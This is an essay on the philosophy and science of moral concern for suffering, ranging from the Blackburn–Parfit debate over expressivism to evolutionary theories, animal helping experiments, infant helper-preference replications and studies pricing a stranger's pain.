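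Blackburn also answers people who are troubled that our sentiments are merely contingent. If we learn that we think something is necessary only because our minds happen to be unable to picture the alternative, we have good reason to doubt that it is. But to undermine a moral belief in the same way, we would have to discover that it would be morally all right to feel differently. He thinks it is not all right to approve of cruelty to dogs. If it were, it would be hard to go on believing that we must not be cruel to them.

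Blackburn contrasts this with taste. A chemical called phenol-thio-urea is bitter to some people and bland to others, and neither group is making a mistake. Once we know this, we have no wish to insist that it is really bitter. People who enjoy brutality also differ from the rest of us, but he thinks they are depraved and therefore bad judges.

Critics have challenged Blackburn's argument at several points. *Quasi-Dependence* (Berker 2020) sets it out in steps. Blackburn first takes "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean the same as "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". He then explains what attitude someone would express by saying the second sentence. He opposes that attitude, so he can deny the sentence, and his denial is a moral judgement.

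According to Berker, most critics attack the last step. They say that we can also read "because we disapprove of it" as a claim about what morality is, made from outside morality, and that expressivists have to accept the claim on this reading. *Quasi‐realism and Relativism*, a review of one of Blackburn's books, raises a related worry. If an ethic reflects people's attitudes, different attitudes seem to produce different ethics, each with an equal claim to truth. Blackburn would answer that "equal claim to truth" is itself a verdict on the dog-kickers' ethic, and that he does not accept that verdict.

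Berker himself attacks the first step. Suppose that we are required to do whatever produces the most happiness. Then if an act were not required, it would not produce the most happiness. But an act is required *because* it produces the most happiness, not the other way round. So a "because" sentence does not mean the same as an "if" sentence, and Blackburn has not yet explained what the "because" sentence means. This is a serious gap in the theory, since people constantly say what makes an act cruel or wrong. Berker thinks expressivists may be able to fill it by starting from a different use of "because", as in "she dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar", where the word introduces the basis of someone's attitude. Perhaps a person who says that kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog is voicing disapproval based on the dog's pain. He thinks this proposal also has a problem.

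Berker's objection shows that Blackburn must explain more before he can claim to have recovered everything people mean when they deny that kicking dogs would become right if we liked it. The objection does not force him to say that kicking dogs would become right.

### Parfit's rejoinders

Parfit thought the moral reading of the question was not enough. He accepted that an expressivist can consistently answer yes when asked whether cruelty is really wrong. But he was asking what it would be for that answer to be true, and he said this was not a question within morality.

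In *All Souls Night* Blackburn gives two answers. The first is that "cruelty is wrong" is true if and only if cruelty is wrong, which he admits is boring. The second is to point to the grounds for the judgement, such as the victim's pain, as Bill would point to Eclipse's fitness and his champion jockey. He adds that Parfit's own explanations are no richer. Parfit says an act's wrongness consists in there being decisive reasons against it, which is another moral claim. This is a fair reply, because Parfit himself thought we can define normative words only by using other normative words.

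Parfit also asked in what sense Blackburn could call other people's moral opinions bad, rather than merely different from his own. Blackburn replies that nobody confuses the two. He can lie awake worrying that some people who disagree with him are right, which is different from worrying that they disagree with him. Parfit accepted that each of us has to give priority to his own present point of view. So neither philosopher can step outside his own convictions to check them, and a sincere dog-kicker could use the language of either. He could tell Blackburn that our tenderness deserves contempt, or tell Parfit that he, not we, has seen the truth about reasons. The remaining dispute is whether Parfit says anything more than Blackburn does when each says that the dog-kicker has missed a truth.

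In reply, Parfit suggested that Blackburn should accept that there are some reasons everyone must acknowledge, whatever their sympathies and inclinations, and said that this would bring him closer to "Hume's real view". Hume calls many policies and demands reasonable or unreasonable. Parfit thought Hume could do this only by forgetting his official theory, which holds that reason alone never moves us and that a passion cannot be contrary to reason.

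Blackburn denies any conflict. He thinks Hume was asking which parts of the mind are at work when we act, and was not forbidding anyone to use the word "unreasonable". A man who flies into a rage because another driver overtakes him is being unreasonable. Hume would place the fault in the man's temper, since he saw the road clearly. Blackburn concedes that one sentence in the *Treatise* needed amending, which says that actions cannot be reasonable or unreasonable.

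Blackburn also thinks that Parfit's sentence about reasons everyone must acknowledge has two meanings. He applauds it if it is a moral demand, like "you must pay your debts, whether you want to or not". If it means that people cannot help acknowledging these reasons, he thinks it is false, because the husband who maltreats his wife does not acknowledge them. Blackburn would tell this man that her distress is a decisive reason to treat her better. He avoids saying that the man *has* the reason, because that sounds like a description of what the man cares about. Parfit wanted a third meaning, on which the man has the reason whatever he cares about, and this is more than a demand by the speaker. That meaning is hard to defend as a reading of Hume, who wrote as though shared sentiments would normally be enough and had no need of a reason that binds people who lack them.

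### Truths that leave everyone unmoved

Blackburn's main objection to Parfit is that everyone could know moral truths of Parfit's kind without being affected by them. He asks whether there could be a society whose members have all the right beliefs about reasons, including the belief that they are reasons, but none of the concerns, desires or feelings that go with them. Everyone there would agree that the dog's pain is a decisive reason to stop jabbing it, but those jabbing it would carry on without any guilt.

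He thinks there could not be a people whose moral beliefs had no connection at all with what they did or felt, because we would have no grounds for calling those beliefs moral. He compares this with money. One person may not care about being paid, and people often do things for their families without charge, but if nobody anywhere wanted coins and notes, they would not be money. In the same way, a whole society can persist in a practice that it knows at some level to be wrong, but only because its members do usually care about right and wrong.

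Parfit took an earlier version of this charge to be the question of whether we should do what we should do, and replied that this is hardly an open question. Blackburn responds that the question was always how believing something is connected with being moved by it, not what we should do, and that adding another belief about what we should do does not supply the connection.

How damaging this is depends on what one wants from moral truths. Parfit separated what we should do from what moves us, so he could accept that Blackburn's strange society is possible and still say that its members ought to care. But even if truths like Parfit's are as secure as arithmetic, they can protect a dog only when somebody cares about them, and the sentiments that then restrain people are the ones Parfit thought could not make cruelty matter.

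### A human project and a human point of view

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks that sentiment was never strong enough to restrain people by itself. *The Lure of the Peak* (Kitcher 2012), his review of *On What Matters* for The New Republic, describes ethics as an unfinished project that human beings began tens of thousands of years ago. Our ancestors lived in small mixed bands, as chimpanzees do, and their limited ability to respond to one another's wishes made their lives together tense. So they began to discuss and agree on rules, probably at first about sharing food and not starting fights, with punishment for anyone who broke them. Later generations drew on pride, shame, solidarity and the fear of gods. Different societies tried different rules over perhaps fifty thousand years, and Kitcher thinks today's ethical practices descend from the most successful of these experiments.

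This gives the condemnation of cruelty support that Mencius's story lacks. A rule can survive when compassion fails, because neighbours will enforce it. The account of prehistory is largely conjecture, though, and Kitcher says his sketch is probably not satisfactory as it stands.

Kitcher also wants to explain moral progress without truths of Parfit's kind. On his view, we make progress by solving problems, as we do with a technology, and not by getting nearer to a fixed destination. The reformers who abolished slavery had learned ordinary facts about what other people suffered and wanted, and they corrected a failure to respond to those people. Parfit would ask why anyone should count that failure as a problem, since many slave-owners did not. Kitcher thinks this question demands a starting point nobody has, because people always begin with values they have inherited and can ask only whether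 to change them. This seems right as an account of how people improve their morals, but Parfit could still object that calling something a problem assumes there is a reason to change it.

Williams attacks the demand for an outside standard more directly in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay on whether it is a mere prejudice to care specially about human beings. He says that people who feel human life is absurd because we are so small in the universe are muddled. They think that our activities fail some test of cosmic significance, when they should conclude that there is no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, our activities can have or lack significance only from our own.

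Williams did not mean that whatever we do from our own point of view is fine. Grau (2016) defends the essay in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and quotes him as saying that we have reasons to extend our sympathies to other animals, and that this "is already a human disposition". Williams thought that we could not care equally about all suffering even if we tried. He said that an observer who really took on the suffering of every creature would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Our concern for the dog therefore has to be a human concern, with human limits.

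Williams also thought that caring specially about humans works differently from racism. Racists who have to defend themselves cite supposed intellectual or moral weaknesses in their targets, whereas "it's a human being" seems to serve as a reason on its own. The philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that this difference is merely contingent, since racists could treat race in the same unargued way. Grau replies that a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one. This is the tradition's central claim, and it is plausible, but a deep attachment is not necessarily a good one. As Williams knew, people have used loyalty to their own kind to excuse much cruelty. Grau finds the arguments against factory farming utterly convincing, but he has to draw that conviction from his other sympathies, because the category "human being" does not support it.

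Parfit could also say that Williams has refuted a view Parfit doesn't hold. When Parfit said that suffering matters, he did not mean that it matters to some cosmic observer, just as sums can be true without anyone observing them. Williams's essay is a good answer to people who despair at the size of the galaxy, but a weaker answer to Hare's Swiss guest, who worried about whether anything is worth caring about.

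### Do people behave worse if they think morality is relative?

All these philosophers assume that a person can accept that morality rests on human attitudes and still condemn cruelty as firmly as before. Some psychologists have run experiments that bear on this assumption.

*Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* (2013), by Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak, describes two experiments. In the first, some participants read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation, others read an absolutist argument against it, and a control group read neither. All of them then had a chance to cheat to win a raffle. Those who had read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat than people in either of the other groups. In the second experiment, people who had read a definition of morality in absolutist terms said they were less willing to commit petty theft than people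 who had read a relativist definition.

In another experiment, a street canvasser asked passers-by to donate to a charity for poor children. The canvasser prompted some to think that there are moral facts and others to think that there are none. The first group was twice as likely to give as either the second group or a control group. In an online follow-up, people given the first prompt said they would give more to a charity of their choice than people given the second.

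Compared with the control groups, reading about relativism seemed to make people behave worse in the raffle. On the street, believing in moral facts seemed to make people more generous, while doubting them seemed to do little harm. Psychologists have had a lot of trouble repeating experiments in which a few words change what people do minutes later, so neither result deserves much weight on its own.

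There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Moral Relativism, Religion, Darwinism and Unethical Behavior* cites Lu and colleagues, who found that people who had visited many countries cheated more than people who had visited only one or two. The proposed explanation is that contact with many cultures makes morality seem relative. But some people lie about their past to get into paid online studies, and someone who invents a trip abroad might well cheat in the study too. People who travel widely may also differ in other ways from people who travel less.

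Even if these effects are real, we can learn little from them about Hume's tradition. Rai and Holyoak gave people a relativist argument for tolerating a serious injury to girls, and Blackburn would reject that argument as firmly as Parfit would. The argument may have led readers to think that breaking rules is excusable, which is no part of the view that moral verdicts express sentiments. The experimenters measured cheating, theft and giving to charity, and people may well be readier to cheat in a raffle than to hurt someone. A better test would be to explain to people that their horror at cruelty comes from sentiment, and then see whether they were any less willing to stop the man with the stick.

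## Human nature and the evolution of concern for others' suffering

Hume asked his readers to grant that people have some of the dove in them as well as the wolf and the serpent, but he had no theory of how this mixture arose. Evolutionary biologists have several theories, which give different reasons to expect people to spare some victims and not others. A trait with an evolutionary explanation is an obvious candidate for being part of human nature, although some philosophers of biology deny that human beings have a nature.

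### Species without essences

In 1986 the philosopher David Hull argued against the old idea that human nature is a set of properties that every human has, that no other animal has, and that make someone human. He pointed out that members of a species vary. All of them may occasionally share a trait that no other species has, but only temporarily, and the trait is not what makes them members. A baby who will never learn to speak is human because her parents are. If Hull is right, Mencius was wrong to say that a person without compassion would not be human.

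Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts Hull's argument but defends a more modest idea of human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. He compares describing it to describing the typical features of a bird in a field guide. He counts walking on two legs, speech and the fear of unexpected noises as part of human nature, even though some people cannot speak and many other animals fear noises too. The properties need only be common among humans and have the right kind of evolutionary history. Machery adds that human nature can change, and that there is nothing wrong with lacking part of it.

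The requirement about history excludes many things. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but Machery does not count this belief as part of human nature because people learn it by touching water. Evolution gave them the sense of touch, but the belief is not a modified version of an older trait. Shame, by contrast, probably developed from an emotion that the common ancestors of humans and great apes already had.

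On this definition, the aversion to causing suffering could be part of human nature even if the judgement that cruelty is wrong is not. The aversion may be like shame, an old emotion that evolution has reshaped. The judgement may be more like the belief that water is wet. Every child gets hurt, hates it, and sees other children hating it, and perhaps most children work out from this, with some help from adults, that it is wrong to hurt people for fun. Being learned would not make the judgement more fragile, since hardly anyone stops believing that water is wet. Being part of human nature does not make a trait hard to change either, since people who live beside a railway soon stop jumping at the trains.

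Ramsey (2012), in *Human nature in a post-essentialist world*, argues that Machery's account is scientifically suspect and not very useful. He proposes looking instead at how traits cluster across the different lives that humans can lead. On Machery's account, people who feel little for others are exceptions to human nature, like people who cannot speak, whereas Ramsey's approach includes such differences in the description of human nature. Choosing between the two definitions does not change the evidence about how many such people there are or how they came to be that way.

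### Callous children and heritability

A stable trait has to be developmentally robust, meaning it appears across a wide range of upbringings. Children need to hear other people to learn to speak, but speech is still robust because almost every household provides enough talk. Concern for others might likewise need some affection in early childhood and still be robust, if nearly all children get that much.

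Heritability measures how much genetic differences contribute to differences between people in a trait, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that the trait is built into human nature. *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005) illustrates the distinction. Teachers in England and Wales rated 3,687 pairs of twins for callous-unemotional traits, such as showing little guilt or little regard for other people's feelings. The researchers then selected the same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored far above average and looked at the other twin's score. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the identical twins of very callous children resemble them more than the fraternal twins do, this suggests that genes explain part of the difference between callous children and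 the rest.

The study found that genes strongly influenced high levels of callousness. Among callous children who also behaved badly, genes had an extremely strong influence on the bad behaviour, and sharing a home did not make twins more alike in it. Among badly behaved children who were not callous, genes and the shared home each had a moderate influence on the behaviour.

These results are about why some children care less than others. They do not show how many children care, or whether children would care under a different upbringing. A trait can be nearly universal without being highly heritable. Almost everyone has two legs, but the heritability of having two legs is close to zero, because most people with fewer have lost one through accident or illness. A highly heritable trait can also vary a great deal, as hair colour does. The researchers also defined extreme callousness relative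 to other children, so the study could have produced the same figures if every child in the country were twice as kind.

Heritability also depends on which people researchers sample. If nearly all families in a study are reasonably kind, differences between homes will explain little, and genes will seem to matter more. The figure could be much lower in a sample that included children from war zones and bad orphanages. Estimates also vary with the method. Viding, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Genetics of callous-unemotional behavior in children*, note that twin studies routinely put the heritability of callousness above 50 per cent. Their own estimate, based on common genetic variants in the DNA of unrelated children, was near zero. The DNA method misses rare variants and the effects of combinations of genes, so the twin figure may still be right, but nobody has found the genes that would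 account for it.

Upbringing can matter even when genetic influence is strong. The Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health (ACAMH, 2020) reports that warm, consistent parenting can buffer the genetic risk of callousness. In *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, Viding and McCrory (2017) treat callous traits in childhood as a sign of raised risk and do not describe any child as a psychopath. The twin studies are therefore compatible with the view that concern for others is robust in most children but depends more on good parenting in a few.

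### Kin, partners and bullies

Natural selection could have produced concern for others' suffering in several ways, of which parental care is probably the oldest. Mammals that ignored their crying young would have left few descendants, so mothers evolved to find the cries hard to bear. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, suggest that empathic concern began here and then spread to other members of social groups. On this account, people should feel tender towards babies and anything that looks or sounds like one. This most easily explains why a passer-by would mind seeing a man jab a dog with a stick, since a dog yelps and has large eyes and a soft face. We should expect less concern for adult enemies and for creatures that suffer silently, such as fish.

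Kin selection can extend concern to other relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread even if helpers have fewer children of their own, because relatives often carry the same gene. His rule is that selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the number of offspring the recipient can expect to gain, and *c* is the number the helper can expect to lose. The value of *r* is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for an uncle and his nephew, 1/8 for first cousins, and roughly 0 for strangers.

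Suppose that wading into a river to save someone reduces the rescuer's future children by 0.2 on average, because he might drown, and increases those of the person in the water by 1. Selection favours the rescue if *rb*, their relatedness multiplied by this benefit, is more than 0.2. It therefore favours rescuing a brother, where *rb* is 0.5, or a nephew, where it is 0.25, but not a cousin, where it is 0.125.

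The same arithmetic applies to harm. If a man gains 0.1 by stealing food from someone who loses 0.3, selection works against the theft when the victim's loss multiplied by *r* is greater than the thief's gain. So it works against robbing a brother (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15) but not a cousin (0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375). People don't calculate this, but they could have evolved a rule of thumb, such as being gentle with the people they grew up with, which would also protect an adopted child. Kin selection gives no reason to expect people to spare strangers.

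Reciprocity, which Robert Trivers described in 1971, can protect people who are not related. If I lose 1 by helping you and would gain 3 from your help, helping you benefits me on average as long as there is more than a one in three chance that you will return the favour. Clavien (2012), in *Kitcher's Revolutionary Reasoning Inversion in Ethics*, points out that scholars in the humanities often confuse this with Hamilton's theory. Help that brings the helper a net benefit within their lifetime is not altruism in Hamilton's sense, which requires a permanent loss. Reciprocity leads us to expect people to spare neighbours who can return favours or retaliate. It does not protect prisoners, dying strangers, dogs or the powerless species that Hume imagined.

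People also choose whom to hunt with, trade with and marry, and this may have favoured kindness more widely. A woman who sees a man tormenting a dog learns something about how he might treat her children. If she and others avoid him, he loses potential partners because of his cruelty, even though the dog cannot retaliate. In groups where people could choose their partners, a person who sincerely disliked cruelty would have been a safer choice than one who hid a taste for it. But this pressure works only when other people find out about the cruelty and are free to leave. It would do little to protect a slave, or a wife who has nowhere else to go.

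Groups also punish bullies. In *Moral Origins* (2012), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm drew on reports from dozens of foraging societies in which people mocked, shunned and occasionally killed men who tried to dominate the rest. Boehm thought that over thousands of years this favoured people with self-control and a conscience. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argued that such killings domesticated our species by removing the most hot-tempered men, which reduced what he calls reactive aggression, the kind that flares up in a quarrel. As evidence he points to our faces, which are smaller and less heavily built than those of earlier humans, much as dogs' faces are compared with wolves'.

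Wrangham's theory predicts that people will be peaceful in daily life with members of their own group but capable of great cruelty towards anyone the group has decided to punish. The men who killed a bully had to plan the killing together and carry it out calmly, and Wrangham thinks humans are still very good at this proactive kind of aggression. The theory depends on how often prehistoric groups killed their bullies, which nobody knows.

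Clavien is sceptical about choosing between such explanations. She agrees with the philosopher Patricia Churchland that many selection theories compete to explain human ethics, and that no available test completely rules out any of them. Several mechanisms may have worked together. These mechanisms explain feelings and habits more directly than they explain moral judgements, which according to Kitcher came later, once people had learned to treat a rule as a command.

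### Monkeys, rats and electric shocks

If concern for others is as old as parental care, we should find something like it in other mammals. In 1964 the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to get food by pulling chains. They then wired one chain so that pulling it also shocked another monkey, which the first could see. Most of the monkeys went hungry rather than keep shocking another monkey for food. One pulled neither chain for twelve days, and another for five. Monkeys that had been shocked themselves were more reluctant to shock others.

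Rats will sometimes act to help another rat. Once a day for twelve days, Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues put a rat into an arena where its cagemate was shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could tip the tube's door open with some effort. Of 30 rats, 23 learned to open the door and did so regularly. Only 5 of 40 control rats did, when the tube was empty, held a toy rat, or had a cagemate already free behind a screen. All six females with a trapped cagemate became openers, but almost a third of the males did not. In another test, rats were given two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally quickly, and in about half the trials the free rat left some of the chocolate for the cagemate.

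The obvious rival explanation is that rats like company. The experimenters tried to rule this out by releasing the trapped rat into a separate arena, where the two could not meet, and nine rats kept opening the door for weeks. But all nine had first learned to open it when doing so brought the two rats together. Other psychologists found that rats that started with the separate arena never learned to open the door. They also found that trapped rats often went back into the tube after being released, so they can't have found it very unpleasant.

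Two later findings count against the company explanation. According to *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, rats given an anti-anxiety drug opened a tube to get chocolate but did not open one to free a cagemate. A rat that only wanted company should have opened both. In an experiment described in the same article, rats let a soaked companion out of a pool into their own dry arena, but did not open the door when the pool was dry. However, *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* found that after many trials with a trapped companion, rats kept opening the box when it was empty, which looks more like habit than pity.

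Rats probably open the door partly because another rat is distressed, and partly for company and out of habit. Whether this counts as empathy is still disputed, and the 2026 review *Animal empathy reconsidered* uses the chocolate experiment as its test case. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, notes a striking similarity between the rats' behaviour and that of ants, which dig and bite at whatever is trapping a nestmate, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that ants are compassionate.

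Refraining from cruelty means not causing harm oneself, which is different from a kindness such as freeing a trapped companion. *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of whether rats avoid harming other rats. Each rat could press either of two levers for the same amount of sugar. Once it had shown which lever it preferred, the experimenters made that lever also give a one-second shock to a rat in the next compartment. Over the next three days, 9 of the 24 rats moved significantly away from their preferred lever, compared with 1 of 14 when the lever shocked nobody and none of 8 when the neighbour's shocks were unrelated to which lever the rat pressed. This last comparison suggests that the rats were responding to what their own lever did, and not just to a squealing neighbour.

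The aversion was limited, and most of the rats did not switch levers significantly. In further tests, rats would give up a lever that gave two pellets for one that gave a single pellet to spare their neighbour, but not when the harmful lever gave three. All the rats had felt the shocks themselves before the main experiment, and the researchers found that this experience made rats more reluctant to press the harmful lever. When the researchers temporarily shut down the anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the brain associated with empathy for pain in humans, the aversion disappeared. Christian Keysers, one of the senior researchers, said in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats* that nobody knows whether the rats' motives were selfish or altruistic.

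This uncertainty about motive matters less for the origins of human concern than it may seem. A rat may spare its neighbour just to avoid the squealing that upsets it, but the neighbour is still spared. However, an animal with this motive could escape the noise just as well by moving out of earshot. The monkeys and rats show an aversion to harming others, but the experiments give no evidence that they judge harming to be wrong.

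Rats are also selective about whom they help. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, from Ben-Ami Bartal's group, reports that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of a different strain. After living with just one rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats fostered from birth by a family of another strain grew up to free strangers of the foster strain, but not strangers of their own. So relatedness alone did not lead rats to help. They seem to have relied on familiarity with a strain, which is the kind of rule of thumb that kin selection could favour.

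### Raids and wars

Chimpanzees sometimes kill outsiders rather than just ignoring them. In the 1970s, at Gombe in Tanzania, the males of one community hunted down the males of a smaller group that had split off from it and killed them one by one. In 2014 Michael Wilson and his colleagues pooled about fifty years of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and counted 152 killings, 58 of them observed and the rest inferred or suspected. About two thirds were attacks on members of other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim by eight to one. They found only one suspected killing among bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, so we cannot simply infer our ancestors' behaviour from that of chimpanzees.

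The economists Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked whether kindness within a group and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together. In their computer model, each person is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). An altruist gives up 0.01 to provide a benefit of 0.02 to the group, which is split among 26 people, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. Tolerant people gain by dealing with tolerant members of other groups, while parochial people miss these gains. So altruism and hostility, taken separately, are both bad for the person who has them, and selection within a group tends to remove them.

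War changes this. The only people who fight are parochial altruists, who are hostile to outsiders and willing to die for their own side. When two groups are hostile to each other, the chance of war depends on the difference in their numbers of fighters. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other are parochial altruists, the chance of war is 20 per cent. In that war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die, and if the stronger group wins, so do half of the remaining people in the losing group. The winners' children then take over the losers' land. A parochial altruist would still leave more descendants by becoming a tolerant egoist, but groups with many parochial altruists mostly fight, and beat, groups with few, and this can outweigh the altruists' disadvantage within their own group.

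Choi and Bowles ran the model for many thousands of generations, with 20 groups and conditions meant to resemble those of foragers more than 7,000 years ago. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and about a quarter of dealings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of dealings were hostile. The population could pass from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. War killed 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation, less than a third of Bowles's earlier estimate from archaeology and studies of foragers, so the warlike state did not need an implausible amount of killing.

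The model shows that war could have made people both generous and hostile, but not that it did. Choi and Bowles deliberately left out another way altruism can spread, through successful groups sending out more emigrants, so they have not shown that altruism needed war. They acknowledge that there is no evidence for the genes they imagined. Their altruists also differ from Hume's benevolent person, because all they do is contribute to shared goods and fight. A group of dutiful soldiers who felt nothing when a child cried would do just as well in the model. The model helps explain why concern might stop at the edge of the group more than it explains where concern came from.

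There is some evidence that people favor their own group over outsiders. Choi and Bowles cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group. They could also pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous, and when the victim came from their own group, they punished an outsider more severely than one of their own. Machery mentions bias against outsiders as an example of a trait that someone might count as part of human nature. On his definition, both this bias and the aversion to causing suffering could be part of human nature, but that would not make either of them better or worse.

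If both traits are natural in this sense, people could be reliably horrified when they see someone torture a neighbour and much less troubled when the victim is an enemy. But hostility to outsiders may be easier to change than the word "natural" suggests. Choi and Bowles say there is ample evidence that teaching, and even accidental exposure, can redirect it or override it altogether.

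## The felt resistance to causing suffering

If the aversion to harming is robust, it should appear early in childhood and persist in adults who would gain by ignoring it. Psychologists have looked for it in babies using puppet shows, and in adults by offering them money to let someone receive electric shocks.

### Puppets on a hill

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies of six and ten months a short play in which a wooden shape with eyes repeatedly tried and failed to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up from behind, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. Once the babies had watched this often enough to lose interest, an experimenter offered them a choice between the helper and the hinderer. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

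Hamlin's review *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* drew on this research to propose that people have an innate moral core, which stays essentially intact throughout life and limits how much later experience can shape their morality.

Even if the babies' preference for the helper is real, it is not an aversion to causing harm, because they only watched one shape obstruct another and had no chance to do so themselves. Reaching for the helper may also be a sensible choice of companion, like the choice of partners that might have favoured kindness among our ancestors. The preference would be better evidence for an early form of moral judgement than for the sick feeling of the woman who sees a man jabbing a dog.

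Damian Scarf and his colleagues argued in 2012 that babies chose the helper simply because they liked seeing the climber bounce up and down when it reached the top of the hill. Hamlin (2015) replied that Scarf's climber had loose eyes, so it did not seem to be looking where it wanted to go. She found that babies preferred the helper when the climber kept its gaze on the top of the hill.

Other laboratories have had trouble repeating these experiments. In one of Hamlin and Wynn's later puppet shows, a puppet tried to open a box to get a toy, and 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that helped it. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed to repeat this result in two attempts. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with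 older babies and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 babies reached for the helper.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers who run the same experiment in many laboratories. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, reports results from 37 laboratories that used the hill play, with usable data from 567 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Of the babies who saw the climber helped and hindered, 49 per cent chose the helper, compared with 26 out of 28 in the original 2007 study. Other babies saw the same pushing done to a lifeless object, and 56 per cent of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance. The team concluded that the preference is weaker than that study suggested, or develops later, or does not exist.

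The method may be at fault. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, who include Hamlin and Lucca, say in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether the idea, the hill play or some effect of the pandemic is to blame. But the consortium confirmed in 67 laboratories that babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them, so large studies of this kind can detect a real preference. That study did not rely on reaching, which gives only one choice per baby. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found that babies of that age looked longer at a helper than at a hinderer in a different scene, involving a ball. It suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure, and it lists five failed replications of the preference for helpers.

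The evidence no longer supports the claim that nearly all babies favour helpers by six months. Some babies, perhaps towards the end of the first year, may notice the difference between helping and hindering in some scenes. Without the six-month claim, we lose the best reason for thinking that a moral core is present before parents have had much chance to teach anything. This does not refute the idea of a moral core, since innate traits can develop late, as beards do.

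### Toddlers and other people's tears

Research on slightly older children examines the aversion more directly, because it concerns real or apparent distress. In a study published in 1992, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues trained mothers to record what their children did when somebody nearby was hurt or upset. The mothers also staged incidents, such as pretending to be hurt. Soon after their first birthday the children rarely tried to help, but by their second birthday nearly all had done so, by patting or hugging the person or fetching something. They also became more likely to make amends when they had caused the distress.

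A child who comforts someone crying may only want the noise to stop, just as a rat may spare another rat to avoid hearing it squeal. In 2009, Amrisha Vaish and her colleagues tested whether children show concern when the victim doesn't cry. Children of 18 and 25 months watched one adult take or destroy another's belongings while the victim kept a neutral face. These children looked more concerned than those who had seen a harmless version, and were more willing to help the victim afterwards. They seem to have worked out that she had a reason to be upset.

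Toddlers also hurt people. Audun Dahl found in 2016 that children in their second year commonly hit, bite or kick others without provocation and without seeming angry, as though to find out what will happen. These acts become rarer as children approach the age of two. Richard Tremblay's longer studies found that physical aggression peaks in the toddler years and that most children then grow out of it.

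So concern at someone else's tears and reluctance to cause them do not appear together as one fully formed trait. A child who is upset by a crying playmate may have bitten him a minute earlier. This fits the suggestion that children learn the judgement against cruelty from experience, much as they learn that water is wet, because playmates reliably cry when bitten. In an earlier study, Zahn-Waxler's group found that children made amends more often if their mothers explained, with feeling, what they had done to the other child. The explanations may have taught the children to care, or mothers may find it easier to explain things to children who already care.

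### The price of a stranger's pain

By adulthood most people are reluctant to hurt a stranger, and in 2014 Molly Crockett and her colleagues measured how reluctant. They paired people anonymously and made one of each pair the decider. The decider repeatedly chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The money always went to the decider, but the shocks would go to the decider in half the choices and to the other person in the other half. At the end, the experimenters picked one choice at random and carried it out.

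People gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare a stranger, according to Oxford University's *In a computer-based test, people were willing to sacrifice twice as much*. They wanted about 30p for each additional shock to themselves and 50p for each additional shock to the stranger. Psychologists call this preference for sparing others over oneself hyperaltruism.

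The group explained its mathematical model of these choices in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*. Suppose one option offers *m* more pounds and *s* more shocks than the other. Its extra value to the decider is (1 − κ)*m* − κ*s*, where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a penny, while someone with a κ of 1 will not accept one shock for any sum. The decider is indifferent when the extra money per extra shock equals κ/(1 − κ), so a price of 20p per shock gives a κ of about 0.17, and 40p gives about 0.29. The model fitted people's choices best when it allowed one value of κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

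The second value is higher but still well below 1. People cared more about a stranger's pain than economists would have predicted, but most would still cause some of it for a small sum of money.

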